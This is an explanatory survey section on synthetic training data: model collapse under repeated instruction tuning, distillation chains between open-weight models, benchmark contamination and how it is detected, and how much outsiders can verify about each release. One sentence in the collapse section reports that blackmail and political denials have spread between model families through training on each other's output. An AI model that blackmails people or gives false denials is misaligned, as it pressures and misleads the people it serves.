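### Repeated instruction tuning with KITE

Most collapse experiments measure how well models predict text. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated instruction tuning in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* and found that ordinary synthetic data widened the gap between a model's strong and weak skills. For example, Llama-3-8B got better at problems about money and worse at algebra. A language model labelled the skills and no expert checked its work, so these skill-level results are approximate.

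Their method, KITE, tries to counteract this in each round:

1. It estimates the model's weak skills from its mistakes, and the model writes 2,000 new questions that target them. To make the questions less predictable, the software multiplies each token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75 and rescales. The 16th most likely token gains a factor of eight relative to the first.
2. The model answers each question ten times. KITE drops the questions whose answers agree most or least, and selects 500 from the middle of the range.
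3. An outside model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checks the answers.
4. The original model trains afresh on the human data and all the synthetic data so far.

The table shows average percentage scores on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. Self-Instruct and three other synthetic methods used the same verifier and training procedure.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With best other synthetic data | With KITE data |
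|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.98 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.90 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.75 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.44 | 59.19 |

None of the models collapsed, as expected with the human data retained. But adding Self-Instruct data made every model worse than training on the human data alone, which fits the regression theory. KITE beat human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Its lead over the best competing method was clearest on primary-school mathematics and was at most one question on GPQA. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose for nine generations, though the gains shrank.

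Luo, Huang and colleagues argue that the verifier doesn't explain KITE's advantage, because the other methods used it too. This is a good reason to attribute the difference between methods to the choice of questions, but it doesn't show that KITE would work without gpt-5-mini. They acknowledge that the checked answers bring in some knowledge from a stronger model.

### How closely this resembles real releases

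Open-weight models form chains in which one model is trained on another's output. *K2-Horizon* trained on output from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose own training data probably included text from earlier models. A phantom "oververbosity" setting appears in the output of both teachers, which suggests that faults can pass from one model to the next.

The chains differ from the experiments that produced collapse in other ways. A new base model usually trains on a vast amount of human text, and many prompts come from real sources such as pull requests. Teachers are often stronger than their students, and reinforcement learning with tests adds information that no earlier model's output contained. There have also been only a few generations since Self-Instruct.

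Instruction tuning comes closer to the conditions for collapse. Model-written responses have replaced most human ones, and *K2-Horizon* trained on mostly unfiltered responses until its final phase. Runaway error still seems unlikely, but a gradual loss of unusual methods, styles and opinions is more plausible and could easily fail to show up in average benchmark scores.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies models that repeatedly train on one another's output. In its theory, a model avoids collapse if the information from every source it learns from can be traced back to something stable, such as human data or a model that no longer changes. One source without such a link is enough to cause collapse, even if the model also learns from a stable one. The proofs cover simple statistical models. Applied loosely to open-weight releases,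 the result is reassuring as long as every model family keeps training on human data, because the links between families then still lead back to that data.

Models that avoid collapse can still become more alike. Wu, Zhou and Su cite a 2025 analysis of linear regression in which mutual training improved the models but also made their behaviour more similar. Several companies' models may each give varied answers while the differences between the companies disappear. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) states in its title the benefit of keeping models different. Knowledge collapse is a continuing narrowing of ideas.

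The evidence on released models covered here is indirect. Shared phrases and the transfer of blackmail and political denials between model families show that particular behaviors spread, but not that models are becoming more alike overall. Researchers could measure overall similarity by giving successive releases the same open-ended prompts and comparing the variety within each model's responses with the differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues say diversity is already falling and argue that this deserves more attention than catastrophic collapse.

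### A developer that declined synthetic pre-training data

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Its developers added no text generated by language models to the 30 trillion tokens used in pre-training, and they tried to remove AI-written text from the web pages, code and books they collected. Any language model used to clean the pages could only keep or delete existing text. Some of the web pages date from as late as September 2025, so some AI-written text probably remained.

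The developers say they avoid distillation because abilities copied from another model lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long reinforcement learning, and they don't cite model collapse. The ban on synthetic text applies to pre-training, but the model later learns from its own output through reinforcement learning and self-distillation. Microsoft AI also reports using no distillation from other companies' models.

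The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without synthetic pre-training data or another company's model as a teacher. Showing that avoiding them made the model better would require training a second model the same way but with synthetic data.

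## Benchmark contamination and what outsiders can check

In nearly every experiment described so far, researchers judged a dataset by the benchmark scores of the model trained on it. Those scores can be misleading if the training data included the test questions, their answers or close restatements of either, a problem called benchmark contamination. Developers try to prevent it by decontamination, usually by searching the training data for text that overlaps with the tests and deleting it.

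Synthetic data can contain test material that nobody copied into it. A teacher model trained on a benchmark may reproduce one of the questions, perhaps reworded, when a pipeline prompts it for a hard physics problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that distilled and synthetic text can still lead a student model to the right answers after a developer has deleted the original questions.

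Test material can also enter through the seeds. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, warns that a dataset's "train" split may contain the test set of an existing benchmark. Seeds can be close to a test even when they contain none of its questions. The *K2-Horizon* browsing pipeline, for example, started from websites that two benchmarks use, so the model practised on some of the same sites.

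The effect of a leak on a real model's score is hard to measure because the leaked questions may also be easier or better known than the rest. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem by generating 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values for one setting. Nothing in the task shows which value is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer scores about 25%. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on the same tasks. Seeing the answer in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, so a leaked answer can help even when the test question no longer matches the training text. The size of the gain depends on the training set-up.

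### How K2-Horizon searches for test questions

The *K2-Horizon* team used a modified version of decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, for some items, a passage. A document that copies only the question then scores lower than one that copies everything.
2. It builds an index of the short runs of tokens in these texts. For questions, the team raised the length of a run from five tokens to eight, to reduce chance matches.
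3. It looks for these runs in every training document. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token.
4. It scores the overlap. An unusual phrase adds more to the score than a common one, and the shorter the benchmark item, the closer the match must be.
5. It deletes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other benchmarks can't assume the data is free of matches.

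The team removed 88,625 documents and had not finished removing another 8,462 when it compiled the figures. The software flagged the highest share of documents, 0.026%, in a collection of instruction-style data for pre-training. The next highest, 0.017%, was in texts that a model had written from retrieved web documents.

Because the corpus is huge, even these tiny percentages represent many matches. The software found 117,227 matches with MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 test questions, or roughly eight per question on average. It found none with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, or the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

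A result of zero means only that the software found no near-copies. The team acknowledges that its method won't find paraphrased or translated items. The same limit applies to *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a synthetic reasoning dataset. The paper argues that its benchmark gains are unlikely to come from contamination, because the dataset's questions share no run of eight words with GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence against copying, but a model that restates a question from memory could easily avoid repeating eight words in a row.

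### A contest problem in new words

Replacing one word in the train question can hide it from a search for eight-word runs. If each time of day counts as one word, the question has 14 words and therefore seven runs of eight, all containing "arrives". If a teacher writes "pulls in" instead, no run matches, and the software never scores the overlap. For Marin, a project that develops language models in public, Held describes a search for exact runs of 13 words. It removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the raw data. Longer runs produce fewer false alarms, but the train question contains only two runs of 13, and changing any word except the first or last prevents both from matching.

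*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. One problem on the contest site Codeforces asks for an ordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$ whose "Manhattan value", a sum of distances, equals $k$. The SFT data for Olmo 3 contains the same task in different words, followed by a program offered as the solution. Both versions include the words "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed", so a search for shared eight-word runs would find a match. But many contest problems contain that phrase, and deleting every document that includes it would remove a lot of uncontaminated data. The K2-Horizon method avoids this by giving stock phrases little weight, so it would probably miss the reworded problem.

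Even a person who read both texts might not know whether to delete some matches. Another Codeforces problem is the easy version of a cake-cutting puzzle whose hard version is in Olmo 3's data. Spiesberger and colleagues count the pair as duplicates because a model that can solve the hard version can also solve the easy one. But a person preparing for a contest would also practise on harder problems of the same kind.

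### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such pairs by converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared four benchmarks with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. For two of the benchmarks, they then used a Gemini model to classify whether the closest matches were the same task, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the matches classified as the same.

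They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage that each method would have removed.

| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Runs of 13, as for GPT-3 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Matches of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
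| All methods tested, combined | 10.9 | 0.6 |

This is strong evidence that word matching misses most restatements. The share of problems with a duplicate is less certain. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates, but false positives inflate the figures. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate among 100 candidates even if none did. The second check should reduce this error, but it is unclear by how much. The MBPP result also reflects how ordinary the exercises are. One asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such a function.

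*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes another approach, a search tool that matches similar words as well as identical ones. It lists 36 benchmark items that only this search flagged, with a manual verdict on each. One match judged to be contamination was a sentence stating that charges in a direct-current circuit flow in one direction. The sentence answers a test question, but it also states a fact that a model ought to learn.

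Such duplicates distort a benchmark if they raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on restatements of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, the same level as on the half used for training. It didn't improve on a related test of detective puzzles, though this is weak evidence because it scored close to chance throughout. They call this pattern shallow generalisation. However, training on restatements of items from MBPP, a coding test, also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real gain in coding ability.

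In a further experiment, the researchers aimed for a realistic level of contamination by including four restatements of each of 125 MuSR items in 10,000 training examples. Three models gained 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that weren't restated. Accidental contamination would probably be lower, because the researchers estimated the rate from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and because restating 125 items at once made one training example in twenty a MuSR puzzle.

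### Questions modelled on benchmarks

Some developers deliberately write training questions that resemble benchmarks. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA took questions from the training portions of many public datasets, but not the held-out test portions, and had a model write new ones with the same structure, subject, difficulty and answer format. Some of the new examples also included relevant knowledge or an explanation. To test the data, NVIDIA continued pre-training an earlier model for 100 billion tokens. The table shows percentage scores before and after the new questions were added.

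| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Coding, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Common sense | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA. If the model picks at random on every question it can't otherwise answer correctly, the share it answers correctly without guessing rose from about 8% to 23%.

Much of the unusually large gain on GPQA probably came from familiarity with the test's format, and some from new scientific knowledge. The data covered science and explained some of its answers, so it could have added knowledge. But a large gain in knowledge should also have raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that includes plenty of science, and that score rose by only 1.8 points. The model also started close to chance on GPQA despite doing fairly well on MMLU-Pro. It may already have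 contained relevant knowledge that it couldn't apply in GPQA's format until it was trained on the new questions.

NVIDIA could separate the effect of the question format from that of the scientific content by training two more models, one on questions in the same format about unrelated subjects and another on the same science written as ordinary prose. If the first model matched the published gain, the format would explain it.

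Using training portions this way makes models harder to compare, because a model trained on a benchmark's kind of question has an advantage over one that wasn't, even if both have the same scientific knowledge. It isn't contamination in the strict sense, since no test question enters the data. Spiesberger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt that calls a related practice "training on the test task".

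### What each release lets an outsider check

The Olmo 3 findings were possible only because the model's developers published its training data. Other developers of open-weight models publish much less, or publish different things.

| Release | What developers publish about post-training data | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| V4, from DeepSeek | a description in prose | tests of the finished model |
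| *K2-Horizon* | the pipelines, but not the records they produced | the pipelines' checks, on newly generated records |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | a collection of datasets, training recipes and RL environments | searches of the published records, and grading in the environments |
| Olmo 3 | datasets for SFT, preference training and RL | searches of the records, and some of the answer checks |
| Snowball, from Marin | data, code and decisions for over 100 trial models | the steps from the base model to the final one |

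DeepSeek V4's data is the hardest to check. Its technical report explains how specialist models are used to train the final one, but its model card covers the post-training data in three sentences and mentions neither correctness checks nor decontamination. Outsiders can test the model on newly written questions, but they can't confirm how DeepSeek selected its training answers.

Olmo 3's training data is public, so outsiders can check it for benchmark contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the RL data for one of the models contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error. The researchers warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would punish a developer for being open. Outsiders can also recount the words in the published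 instruction-following responses, or rerun the code where the tests are available.

NVIDIA released the benchmark-like questions for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so an outsider can search them for test items. Repeating the GPQA experiment exactly would be harder, because its description identifies the starting model only as a "Nemotron-family base checkpoint" and doesn't name the datasets that supplied the seeds.

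The *K2-Horizon* team, which calls its models fully open, released 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data and 380 checkpoints. For mid-training and post-training, it released the software that made the data but not the data. An outsider can run the format checker or generate new coding sessions and measure how often they fail. But the teacher models' answers vary from run to run and live websites change, so the new records won't be the ones the model trained on. Outsiders can't search the original records for test questions or recount the 2.3 million coding attempts.

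Published datasets usually contain only data that passed the filters. Outsiders also need the rejected answers to find out how many good ones a filter discarded. Prime Intellect released the rejected answers with SYNTHETIC-1.

Marin's developers also publish their unsuccessful experiments. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, and a public map of more than 100 versions of it with different post-training. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models that involved SFT, RL, preference training and weight merging. Most versions got worse on at least some benchmarks.

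Choosing the best of many versions inflates its score even without contamination, so the number of versions matters. If 100 equally good models were tested on a benchmark with a standard error of 1.6 points, the best would score about 4 points above the average by luck alone. Marin reduces this effect by comparing models on many benchmarks, and outsiders can see from the map how many attempts it made. Other developers presumably try many versions too, but they rarely report how many.

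Held explains that Marin does not republish other people's datasets, so that their creators keep control of them. If a creator withdraws data, nobody can reproduce the original mixture exactly.

### Licences on a teacher's output

Some licences set conditions on models trained on another model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes such a model to begin its name with "Llama". The licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a notice such as "Built with Qwen" in the documentation.

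These terms probably explain why *K2-Horizon* removed text generated by Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B from the NVIDIA datasets it reused. It releases its models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no such conditions. Developers can do this filtering only if they know which model generated each record. It is also unclear whether the conditions bind a developer whose teacher model was trained on Llama's output.

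The terms a developer faces when recording a model's answers may depend on whose computers ran it, as well as on the model. DeepSeek releases V4's weights under the MIT licence, which sets no conditions on the model's output, but separate terms of service govern access through DeepSeek's own servers.

### Why there is so little public data to check

Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that post-training has no equivalent of the public web pages, books and code that made pre-training possible. People have stored documents for centuries, but when they do a piece of work, they rarely record everything RL needs to turn it into a task that a model can attempt repeatedly: the setting, the intention, the tools and a way to grade the result.

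Software is the main exception, and even there most of the raw material is unusable. Hall traces what happened to the pull requests behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real coding tasks:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 Python projects | about 90,000 |
| Merged, linked to an issue and with a changed test | 11,407 |
| Could be turned into tasks that run | 2,294 |

Only about 2.5% became tasks, and many of those were faulty. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken. Hall compares the work to manufacturing rather than curation, because the missing information may never have existed in any record.

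This shortage makes outside checks harder. Feuer writes that some other new laboratories buy closed datasets, which outsiders can't inspect, from brokers. Developers who rely on public data have few sources to choose from, so they are more likely to draw on the same material as the benchmarks. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists open ways to produce RL environments at scale among the important questions that researchers have barely explored.
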